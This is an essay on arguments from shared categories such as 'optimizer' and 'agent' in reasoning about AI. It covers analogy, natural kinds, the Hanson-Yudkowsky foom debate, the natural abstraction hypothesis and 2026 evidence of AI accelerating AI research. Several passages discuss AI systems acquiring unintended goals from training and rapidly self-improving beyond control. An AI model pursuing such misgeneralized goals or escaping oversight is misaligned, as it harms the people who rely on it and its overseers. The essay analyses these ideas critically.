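# Arguments from Shared Abstractions: Optimizers, Agents and Other General Categories in Reasoning about AI

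## What an argument from a shared abstraction is

A shared abstraction is a general category or model that leaves out most of the detail of the things it covers, so that people can apply it to very different systems. "Optimizer" (a system said to push outcomes toward a target) and "agent" (a system said to act in pursuit of goals) are common examples in writing about artificial intelligence. Writers have applied one term or the other to evolution, the stock market, companies and the procedure that trains a neural network. When they argue from a shared abstraction, they take something people know about evolution or companies, restate it as a truth about optimizers or agents in general, and apply it to AI systems, including some that nobody has built yet.

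This kind of reasoning is much older than AI. Physicists use it whenever they apply a known equation to a new system, and some of their most secure predictions come from it. But an argument based on a weak comparison can have the same form.

### The form of the argument

Written out, the argument is short:

1. System A belongs to category K.
2. By a theory of K, members of K have property P.
3. So A has P.

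*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what natural selection can teach about advanced AI, makes such an argument about aliens. Complex life on another planet would almost certainly trace back to natural selection, since we know of no other natural mechanism that produces functional complexity. Natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, and altruism evolves only under specific conditions. So aliens may well have some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, unless they have left their evolutionary origins completely behind. Nobody has met an alien, so the argument rests entirely on their belonging to the category of products of natural selection. The paper adds that optimists about AI think the comparison fails when extended to machines.

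If every member of K has P and A belongs to K, then A certainly has P. The only doubts are whether A belongs to K and whether the theory holds for all of K or just for the members people have studied. It is also easy to confuse two meanings of K. An economist may prove a result about agents, meaning things with complete and consistent preferences. A company is also an agent in the sense that it signs contracts and sues people, but that doesn't mean the economist's result applies to it.

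Aristotle had a version of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes his "argument from example", which draws a general proposition from a similar case and then applies it to a new one. He argues that the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil. Thebes is a neighbour of Athens, so it would be an evil for Athens to fight Thebes. The only support Aristotle cites for the general proposition is the Phocian war, so the argument would be no weaker if it went directly from that war to one between Athens and Thebes. An argument from a shared abstraction has the same weakness whenever its theory of K rests on a single member of K.

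### Resemblance, track records and mechanisms

Other ways of reasoning reach the same kind of conclusion without a theory of K. An analogical argument infers further similarities directly from known ones. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. Such arguments can reach true conclusions. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did.

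The two kinds of argument can't be distinguished by how abstract they are. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike, and relations can be at any level of abstraction. Reid lacked a general claim about planets and life that had its own supporting evidence.

A forecaster can also make a prediction from how similar cases turned out in the past. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong (a forum that has hosted much of the debate over these arguments), describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline, on average, but finished 1 day before. When researchers asked the same students when they had finished similar tasks in the past, the average answer was also 1 day before the deadline. This method doesn't require an explanation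 of why essays run late, but it does require past cases that closely resemble the new one.

Finally, someone can look inside the system and reason from the mechanism they find. A person who completes a fifth of a project each day can predict from that rate that it will take five days. If all of that person's earlier projects ended just before their deadlines, and this deadline is 30 days away, counting those projects would predict 30 days instead. Reasoning from a mechanism doesn't require a general category. Without any theory of timekeepers, someone who has opened a clock and found that a spring drives it knows that the clock will stop when the spring runs down.

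A good argument from a shared abstraction draws on this last kind. The theory of K explains why members have P, and the arguer has to check that the reason is also present in A.

### A spring and a circuit

Attach a mass of 0.1 kg to a spring on a smooth table. The spring has a stiffness of 10 N/m: it pulls back with 10 newtons for each metre of stretch. Write x for the distance of the mass from its resting point and x″ for its acceleration. Force equals mass times acceleration, so

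0.1 x″ = −10 x, which gives x″ = −100 x.

Now join a coil with an inductance of 0.1 henry to a capacitor of 0.1 farad in a closed loop. Write q for the charge on the capacitor. The voltage across the capacitor is q/0.1, or 10q. The voltage across the coil is 0.1 times the rate at which the current changes, or 0.1 q″. Around a closed loop the voltages add up to zero, so

0.1 q″ + 10 q = 0, which gives q″ = −100 q.

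This is the same equation with a different letter. Any quantity whose second rate of change is −ω² times itself oscillates at ω radians per second. Here ω² is 100, so both systems oscillate at 10 radians per second, and a full cycle takes 2π/10, or about 0.63 seconds. If the mass is pulled out by 2 cm and released, its position follows 2 cos(10t) cm, with a top speed of 20 cm per second. If the capacitor starts with 2 millicoulombs when the loop is closed, its charge follows 2 cos(10t) millicoulombs, with a peak current of 20 milliamps.

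| Role in the equation | Spring | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What oscillates | position of the mass | charge on the capacitor |
| Its rate of change | velocity | current |
| What resists acceleration | mass, 0.1 kg | inductance, 0.1 henry |
| What pulls it back | stiffness, 10 N/m | 1 ÷ capacitance, 10 per farad |
| What drains the energy | friction | resistance |

Anything that follows from the equation alone is true of both systems. Doubling the starting stretch leaves the cycle at 0.63 seconds, and so does doubling the starting charge in the circuit. Friction of 0.2 newtons for each metre per second of speed shrinks the swings to about 37% of their original size after one second, and a resistance of 0.2 ohms also shrinks the circuit's swings by that fraction. Engineers have relied on such matches. The equations for ideal fluid flow have the same form as those for twisting in a solid, and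 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how an engineer can measure the flow of water in a system of pipes to work out the stress in a structure that has not been built yet.

Properties that don't follow from the shared equation can't be carried over from one system to the other. A steel spring deforms permanently if it is stretched too far, and a capacitor's insulation fails if it is overcharged. Each limit depends on the material, and measuring one doesn't help find the other. Each system also stops obeying the equation beyond its limit, so the range over which A belongs to K has to be found separately for each A. Similarly, if friction brings the mass to rest within a minute, we still can't infer how long the circuit will ring without measuring its resistance.

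Two things can also share real mathematical structure that supports no interesting conclusion. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, and "is congruent with", among line segments, have the same formal properties: each thing bears the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so too, because flocking follows from the habits of swans. The formal properties alone do imply that both relations sort their objects into classes that never overlap.

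The philosopher John Norton concludes from cases like these that particular facts about the target system, rather than any universal rule, justify each good inference from some shared properties to others. The relevant fact about the circuit, which can be checked with a voltmeter, is that the capacitor's voltage grows in proportion to its charge, just as the spring's pull grows in proportion to its stretch.

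### Five recurring cases

In arguments about AI, the systems being compared are rarely described by the same equation. These arguments draw on a few systems that differ a good deal from each other.

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. If dark beetles escape birds more often than pale ones and pass on their colour, later generations contain more dark beetles, even if nothing in the process aims at darkness.

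Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. An objective function, a rule for scoring candidates, measures the network's error. The training program works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error most, makes that change, and repeats the process a very large number of times. In the basic version there is only one network, so there is no population, reproduction or death.

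A market is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers trade at prices that move with supply and demand. When frost ruins part of a coffee crop, the price goes up, and some people switch to tea without hearing about the frost.

A firm is an organisation that employs people and sells things under common management. Its managers set targets for it, which nobody does for a market as a whole. But its staff have their own aims, and a firm that loses money for long enough will close regardless of what its managers intended.

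A language model is a neural network trained by gradient descent to predict text. Developers train some of these models further to act, by rewarding completed tasks and connecting the model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model's output then triggers an action, the result comes back to the model as new text, and the loop continues until the model completes the task or stops without finishing it.

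### "Reference class tennis"

People have called all five of these optimizers. A standing suspicion is that the word is most of what they have in common.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) expected AI systems to end up caring about odd correlates of whatever their training rewards, and cited human evolution as a parallel. In a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter asked why anyone should push so hard to put natural selection and gradient descent under the same tag. Another wanted to compare processes only if they shared enough causal structure for lessons from one to apply to the other. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, "we're playing reference class tennis because someone decided to call both processes 'optimization processes.'"

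*Inside/Outside View* credits the phrase to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had used it earlier against the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to forecast the future by finding a class of similar past cases. Yudkowsky objected that one event can seem to belong obviously to two different classes. Someone who classes the invention of the Internet with agriculture gets a different forecast from someone who classes it with television, and neither can force the other to concede. The commenter under Soares's post raised a different problem, that a single class might exist only because of a choice of words.

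Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) made a similar objection about the speed of AI progress. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in what AI systems can do, and its proponents had cited the rapid rise of human abilities as a precedent. Pope took them to be claiming that general factors in the structure of optimization processes caused the human jump and would cause one in AI. That is an argument from a shared abstraction, and Pope was right to dispute the cause it proposes. Evolution works on learners that start from scratch in every generation and lose what they have learned when they die. Developers do not train AI that way, so if the human jump depended on this arrangement, it gives no reason to expect one in AI.

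The critics under Soares's post also asked what else the comparison had predicted about neural networks. Defenders listed parallels. For instance, a species can fit one niche so closely that it does badly elsewhere, much as a network can fit its training data too closely to cope with anything new. The reply was that parallels found after the fact are poor evidence of predictive power. That seems fair, though they are still some evidence.

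In a more interesting reply in the same thread, one commenter conceded that "humans turned out misaligned with evolution, so AIs will turn out misaligned with their training" is not much of an argument by itself. In this view, the comparison is useful for drawing attention to features of AI training that make unwanted goals more likely. Once people have noticed those features, they can forget about evolution and study AI directly. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The evolution argument sucks*, partly agreed. The real argument, in this version, is that reducing the error of a system with very many adjustable parts does not reveal how the system achieves low error, so its behaviour in new conditions remains uncertain. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this, and the argument can be made without mentioning it.

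Using an analogy as a pointer has good precedent. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He rested his case on the many facts that the hypothesis explained. But such an analogy can also mislead. In the nineteenth century some physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks, and for years they searched the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator, the same abstraction that covers the spring and the circuit. Quantum theory eventually explained the spectra in an entirely different way.

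If evolution only suggests what to look for, as the humble reply says, then it doesn't support any conclusion about AI, and all the support has to come from studying AI. Someone who wants to use evolution as even partial evidence must show that it and AI training are alike in the respect that matters, which is what the critics doubted. Calling both of them optimization does not settle this, and neither does listing their differences, since a spring and a circuit differ in almost every way, yet the same equation can describe both. We therefore have to ask, for each of these categories, when it supports inference from one member to another and when it only gives an analogy a new name.

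## The 2008 dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over which abstraction to use

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated for weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog where both wrote, about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They nicknamed this event "foom". Much of the argument was over which shared abstraction to use. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

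Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history would match its impact. But Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Hanson attributed this difference to their abstractions. His came from economists who study growth, while Yudkowsky had developed his own, which few other people had applied.

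### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson had set out the growth view in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He treated economic history as a few long eras, each with a steady doubling time, and called the abrupt changes between them "singularities". Over roughly 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming and then industry each brought much faster growth.

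| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60- to 250-fold | |

The last row doesn't quite follow from the others. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks, so Hanson's range is about three times faster than his ratios imply. He had even less evidence for the date of the next transition. If each era contains a similar number of doublings, the transition is overdue. A comparison with the slow growth of animal brains before humans gave a date of around 2075.

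Hanson thought that only something that replaced human labour could cause such a jump, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. His favoured candidate was brain emulation, a computer model copied from a scan of a particular person's brain. He expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single machine taking over. He cited Douglas Engelbart as a warning. Engelbart's team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, partly to help themselves build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users as well as a few big ones.

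### Optimization in, optimized product out

Yudkowsky instead sorted history by optimization process, which he roughly defined as a process that hits very small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, hardly any arrangement of a car's parts makes something that drives, yet engineers find one. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimization processes.

Yudkowsky then distinguished each process from its products. Natural selection is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction, but it can produce a cat, which is far more complicated. The products seldom change the process. For example, selection works the same way after it produces a better cat, and physicists have the same brains after they develop a new theory. Sex was an exception because it changed how selection operates, and he counted writing and science as weaker exceptions.

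An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove this separation, because its product would be a better version of the process itself. Yudkowsky therefore objected to Hanson's graph of output against time and wanted to plot "optimization power in" against "optimized product out" instead. Within each past era the input had stayed roughly constant, but in a self-improving AI every gain in output would raise the input, which would in turn raise the output.

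Yudkowsky compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. In the equations that follow, x is a system's capability, x′ is its rate of improvement, and x starts at 1. Without feedback, x′ = 1 and x = 1 + t. With proportional feedback, x′ = x and x = eᵗ. With weaker feedback, such as x′ = √x, x = (1 + t/2)² and each doubling takes longer than the one before. With stronger feedback, such as x′ = x², x = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

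Yudkowsky later described a case of this explosive kind. Under Moore's law, computing power x doubles regularly, so x′ = x as long as the chips' designers think at a fixed speed. If the designers are programs running on those chips, they think x times as fast, and x′ = x². He didn't suppose that real growth would continue to infinity.

So folding the graph is not enough to predict an explosion. The outcome also depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and Yudkowsky had little evidence about that. He pointed out that natural selection, at a roughly constant pressure, did not seem to need exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. But this evidence comes from a single lineage, and it concerns selection improving brains, whereas the argument is about a mind improving itself. Yudkowsky himself called the whole argument "mere analogic reasoning",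 good at best for qualitative predictions.

Hanson tested the theory on the past anyway. If changes to the process drive growth, he reasoned, the biggest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar factors. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

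Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates. In his example, a new kind of wolf that spends 10% more energy and hunts 20% better will replace the old kind, but the same supply of prey will then support fewer wolves. The example shows that a better design can lead to a smaller population. But his reply also leaves very few observations that could count against the theory. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped there were other data to connect them to.

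### The hammer and the hemlock

Yudkowsky had described Hanson's method as extrapolating from surface features, and his own as reasoning from causes. Hanson thought this was the wrong distinction. In a post on 19 November he listed ways of thinking about a hammer. How hard it strikes depends on its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. How hard it is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass, and whether it would look good on a wall depends on its texture and colour. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar colours is superficial for someone packing a tool kit, but central for someone decorating a room. An abstraction is therefore good or bad only for a particular purpose, and Hanson claimed that the economics of growth suited forecasting machine minds.

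Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He argued that putting things in a category already means deciding to "lump these things together for predictive purposes", so someone who uses the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has nearly completed the argument by choosing that category. He therefore thought we have to ask where a category came from, and he asked the same about Hanson's list of hammer properties. Volume and mass don't fully determine how easy a tool is to carry, because a thin pin ten feet long is light and takes up little volume but is hard to pack. People correct the list by picturing the process of packing, and Yudkowsky thought they should use this kind of causal reasoning to draw the boundaries of any category.

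His other example was Socrates. We can predict that hemlock will kill him because he is human and other humans have died of it. Or we can predict it from his biochemistry, knowing that a compound in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle, even if we have never seen anyone drink it. Only the biochemical argument would let us predict how hemlock affects a creature that wasn't human.

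I think Hanson was right that no feature is deep in itself, but calling an abstraction "good for a purpose" doesn't explain how anyone could tell. People know which features matter for carrying a hammer because they have carried many tools, but nobody had watched an economy run on machine minds. Yudkowsky's answer to this was better in principle than in practice, because biochemists understand nerve junctions but nobody in 2008 had a comparable account of a self-improving AI. One commenter under his post said the real problem was how much people think they know about the underlying mechanics. The same commenter pointed out that Hanson's "singularity" might be very broad, but so was Yudkowsky's "optimization process". Yudkowsky's decision to group selection with human thought needed a defence as much as Hanson's category did.

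Yudkowsky's argument was stronger when he discussed what happens to a trend when its causes change. Moore's law had held for decades, but it was the work of human engineers thinking at human speed. Extending the curve past the arrival of engineers who think a million times faster assumes that the engineers' speed doesn't affect the rate of progress. Similarly, people with much the same kind of brain produced the growth in all three of Hanson's economic eras.

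### Does long use vet a category?

Hanson's main reply was that thousands of researchers had vetted economists' abstractions over decades by applying them to other systems that grow as knowledge accumulates. He turned this into general advice in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, which also gives his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, that people accept new abstractions too readily because they are proud of understanding them. To test abstractions, he suggested finding examples and checking which abstract claims hold of them, or looking for patterns in the examples and seeing which abstractions fit. If one abstraction includes another, one can apply both to the same case and compare the answers. He added that no general recipe exists and that each academic field teaches its own tests.

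These checks give a mixed result for growth economics. In many industries and countries, economists have tested claims about diminishing returns and about when machines replace workers or make them more valuable. Part of Hanson's forecast relies on little more than these claims. If a factory can produce a capable worker much faster than people can raise and educate a child, output can grow faster regardless of what the worker is made of.

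The predicted doubling time of a week to a month rests on two ratios, 250 and 60, and more research on modern economies can't add a third. Hanson himself put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. His picture of many separate machine workers trading with one another is also untested. Late in the debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes", much like people but cheaper, and that nobody ever opened one to enlarge the brain or redesign it. Every worker in the economists' data had a human brain, so economists can't learn from it what happens when that changes.

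Long use tests a category only for the claims people have checked, and only in the kinds of cases where they checked them. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that respected physicians before the twentieth century relied on many abstractions that were wrong.

Yudkowsky's category had still been vetted less than Hanson's. He objected that if Hanson ruled out every unvetted abstraction, they could not discuss the most important possibility. His objection is a good reason to keep discussing that possibility, but not to be confident about it.

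### The forecasts in December 2026

A doubling time of 15 years means growth of about 4.7% a year, while a doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. The world economy is still growing by a few per cent a year, so Hanson's transition has not begun, though he never said it would have by now. His guess that brain emulation would cause it looks worse, because AI came from neural networks and brain emulation is still far off.

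About 15 years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* assessed the debate's side predictions and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts that Hanson considered promising, and right to expect AI before emulations. Hanson had correctly expected AI designs to become standardised, so that an improvement in one project would help others. The review also sided with Hanson on the importance of computing power, and concluded that relying on abstractions with a record of successful prediction "looks like a pretty good policy". The sample is small, however, and many of the predictions have little to do with either man's main category.

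In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded a point closer to the centre of his argument. He wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He had thought that rapid gains would need tricks such as self-improvement, but capabilities rose a long way without it. Under his category, feedback was the thing to watch, but for more than a decade progress came mostly from other sources.

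The feedback now seems to have started. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at the AI developer Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, the baseline given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to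 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that year. But whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which the folded graph did not settle in 2008.

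Yudkowsky predicted a loop of this kind, and it is the best evidence so far for his choice of abstraction. It doesn't count against Hanson, who also expected growth to speed up once machines did the work of inventing. They disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. METR estimated a doubling of pace at one company, but we can't tell from that alone whether the company is getting further ahead of its competitors.

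## Natural kinds and the categories that support prediction

Hanson trusted abstractions that had been in use for a long time, and Yudkowsky trusted those that followed causes. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar choice in discussing natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, contrasts gold, a standard example, with dirt. Once chemists have found that one sample of gold melts at 1337 K, they know the melting point of the next sample too. Samples of dirt can be sand, oil or soot, and they share little beyond what defines them as dirt, which is that somebody doesn't want them there.

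A category is projectible when what we find in some members is good evidence about the others. Khalidi defines this for a pair of properties. P is projectible relative to Q if we can legitimately infer from "x is P" that "x is Q". If a stone is an emerald, we can infer that it is green, but not that it is oval. Similarly, "optimizer" may support one conclusion about a new member and not another, so we can't simply ask whether it is a good category. Categories also differ in how many conclusions they support and how reliably. Electrons share only a few properties beyond their mass, charge and spin, but they share them without exception. Tigers have far more in common, but with exceptions, since a change in the ecosystem can stop a tiger from hunting.

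### Green and grue

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that we can't work out from observations alone which categories to use when predicting unobserved cases. His example was the invented word "grue", which Khalidi (2023) defines in *Natural Kinds* by reference to some future time t. A thing examined before t is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. A thing doesn't have to change colour at t to be grue.

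Every emerald examined so far is green and, by this definition, also grue, so the same stones confirm both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalization implies that emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second implies that they are blue. Everyone would predict green, but it is hard to say what justifies that prediction.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and for them the definition of "green" would mention a time.

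Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions than "grue". This resembles Hanson's case for economists' abstractions and has the same weakness. It favours old words without explaining why they worked, so it can't help much with a new category or a new sort of member of an old one. Khalidi suspects that the deepest form of the puzzle has no satisfactory answer. He thinks we can make more progress by asking what holds together the properties of the categories that work.

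The puzzle also shows that a large number of observations can give little support to a prediction. All the emeralds observed so far fall under one half of the definition of "grue", and the odd prediction concerns the other half. Anyone can construct a category like this, such as "mammodel", defined as anything that is either a mammal or a language model. Every mammodel ever dissected had a heart, but this gives us no reason to expect a heart in a language model, and dissecting another million mammals would not give us one.

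### From resemblance to causes

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, probably because natural selection favoured a sense that made everyday predictions succeed. Quine called colour "king in our innate quality space" but "undistinguished in cosmic circles" (quoted in Khalidi, *Naturalizing Kinds*). As a science matures, its theories supply better standards of similarity. Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestors or genes. Quine wrote that things are similar in this later sense to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine" (reproduced in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

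People who sorted animals by shape and habitat put whales with the fish. Some still use "fish" loosely for anything that lives in water, including jellyfish and crayfish, but animals in that group have almost nothing else in common. The zoologists' category covers over 30,000 species and is much more useful for prediction. If a diver brings up an unfamiliar fish, it probably has gills and scales, is cold-blooded and lays eggs. Exceptions include the many sharks that bear live young, and bluefin tuna, which are warm-blooded.

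Quine's account gives little guidance to people who have a word based on resemblance and no mature theory to replace it, as Yudkowsky did with "optimization process" in 2008. Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, gave more specific guidance, which was to look for a mechanism that keeps producing the same properties together. Onishi and Serpico describe his theory as an answer to Ian Hacking's challenge that when a category has fuzzy edges, what groups its members is "not nature but people in concert". Boyd replied that such a mechanism can group members that share a loose cluster of properties, none of them essential. In a species, for example, interbreeding keeps the same traits circulating.

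*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies Boyd's theory to medicine. A disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together because one underlying process produces them. The common cold has no such single process. Many unrelated viruses cause it, so a drug that blocks one patient's virus may do nothing for another patient with the same runny nose. The same problem can arise for any category based on what its members do, as "optimizer" usually is. Two optimizers may behave alike because of different mechanisms, in which case a finding about one may not hold for the other.

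But Boyd's requirement seems too strict. As far as physicists know, an electron contains no mechanism that holds its properties together. Male and female are useful categories across the animal kingdom, even though chromosomes determine sex in humans and temperature often does so in reptiles. Philosophers call categories like male and female functional kinds, meaning that membership depends on what a thing does rather than what it is made of. Slater (2015) argues in *Natural Kindness* that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural kind, and that the stability of the cluster of properties matters instead.

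Stability may be enough for predicting more cases of a familiar sort. For an unfamiliar case we also need to know what the stability depends on, and Khalidi's account is more helpful there. He keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but doesn't require a mechanism that holds the properties in balance. We can write the structure he describes as

Q and C → P → R.

A natural kind is a small set of core properties that, together with background conditions, causes many other properties, some directly and some through the properties it first causes. For gold, the core properties are having 79 protons and a suitable number of neutrons. The background conditions have to include ordinary pressure and a large number of atoms, since a single atom has no melting point.

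Q also cannot be just P under a different name. Khalidi imagines a billionaire who orders a factory to make identical widgets for no purpose. If we hear that something is a widget, we can "predict" that it weighs a kilogram, but only because the blueprint defines widgets that way.

Some social categories are like the widgets. Many countries set legal conditions for permanent residency, and knowing that someone is a permanent resident may let us infer little beyond those conditions. Khalidi thinks "refugee" is different. Refugees have fled hardship or persecution, and they typically go through a period of adjustment and often face discrimination in the country they reach. These experiences result from flight and arrival, so a study of one group of refugees is some evidence about other groups. The line between the two sorts of category isn't sharp, because a legal status can develop effects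 of its own.

Things can also share properties because people copied them. Khalidi mentions corporations as an example and contrasts them with money and marriage, which seem to have arisen independently in different societies. Copying reduces how much evidence a large number of members provides. If a thousand companies took their structure from the same legal template, they are closer to one observation than to a thousand when we ask about an organization that never used that template.

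### Where one mechanism ends

Hacking's worry comes back once we ask what counts as a single mechanism. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention always plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds. Researchers have to choose where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. A surgeon repairing heart valves can treat the heart as a pump that ends at its own walls, but a physiologist studying why fear raises the pulse has to include nerves and adrenal glands.

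The choice of type is just as open. Described coarsely, a chromosome and a warm nest are both switches that send an embryo down one of two paths, but they have little in common in detail. Similarly, natural selection and gradient descent both keep changes that do better by some measure, but only natural selection needs a population. Choosing the coarse description already largely commits someone to calling them one process.

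Khalidi replies that a category can depend on our interests and still pick out a real kind, because we can be interested in finding the divisions in nature and succeed in finding them. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, describes a popular view that many classifications are equally valid for different projects, though this doesn't mean that "anything goes". John Stuart Mill gave the example of fossils, which zoologists sort by family and geologists by period. A fossil's family helps predict the missing parts of its skeleton, and its period helps predict which other fossils lie nearby. Each classification serves someone's purpose, but that purpose doesn't make its predictions succeed. "Aquarium fish" also serves a purpose, but we can infer from it only that people like to look at the fish.

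This fills a gap in Hanson's claim that an abstraction is good or bad only for a purpose. If the purpose is prediction, we can judge the abstraction by checking its predictions. But we can't yet check predictions about systems that haven't been built, so each side in a dispute can draw the category's boundary to suit its conclusion. Craver's argument therefore matters most where people most want a general category to settle the dispute. The best protection against this is to fix the boundary before asking what follows from it.

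### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more ambitious answer, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that very different minds will learn the same abstractions because of how the world is structured. In a turning gear, for example, the motion of each small piece of metal reveals how the whole gear is turning, so if we lost track of one piece we could still recover the rotation from the others. But the jiggling of one atom reveals almost nothing about the far side of the gear. Wentworth expects any good learner to keep track of the rotation and ignore the jiggling.

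In one version of the theory, the abstraction is the smallest summary Λ that leaves the parts X₁ to Xₙ with nothing more to reveal about each other:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

For well-separated pieces of the gear, Λ is roughly the gear's position and speed of rotation. In another version, one repeatedly replaces the states of small groups of parts with random states that fit the other parts, and checks what information survives.

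A proof that covered realistic systems and learners would weaken the objection from human interests, because the structure of the world would determine the categories. It would also give us reason to expect neural networks to share many of our categories, but it wouldn't show that "optimizer" is one of them. Wentworth hoped the theory would make it much easier to find rigorous definitions of optimizers and agency. His critics thought this unlikely, though perhaps worth attempting.

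In 2023, the critics objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits, while real systems are finite, and that several central claims had no proof. They also worried that nobody had run major experiments on what Wentworth regarded as a mostly empirical claim. Wentworth largely agreed about the theory and admitted that he had overstated one claim. He had run some fairly simple checks on small image-recognition networks, but said he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than to build a defensible proof.

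They disagreed more about the choice of variables. The summary Λ depends on how we divide the world into X₁ to Xₙ, and a strange enough division will give a different summary. This problem is close to Goodman's puzzle. Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space. The critics pointed out that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance and direction from it, which is reasonable even though it mixes all the particles. So the theory needs a rule that excludes the strange mixtures and keeps the useful ones, and in 2023 it didn't have one.

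### Four tests

These accounts differ on what a natural kind is, but together they suggest what a category needs for a finding about one member to extend to another. The four tests below combine ideas from these accounts, and none of the philosophers presents them as a list. Suppose someone argues that system A has property P because A belongs to category K.

1. Can we settle whether A belongs to K without assuming that A has P?
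2. Does a mechanism or a proof explain why members of K have P?
3. Have findings in some members of K correctly predicted surprising facts about others?
4. Do we know which differences between members would break the inference?

The first test comes from Khalidi's widgets. If we call a machine an agent because it tries to gain power, we can't then cite its agency as evidence that it will try to gain power. An argument that fails this test is circular, however well it does on the others. Craver's point about boundaries is also relevant, because someone can assume the conclusion by choosing what to count as part of A.

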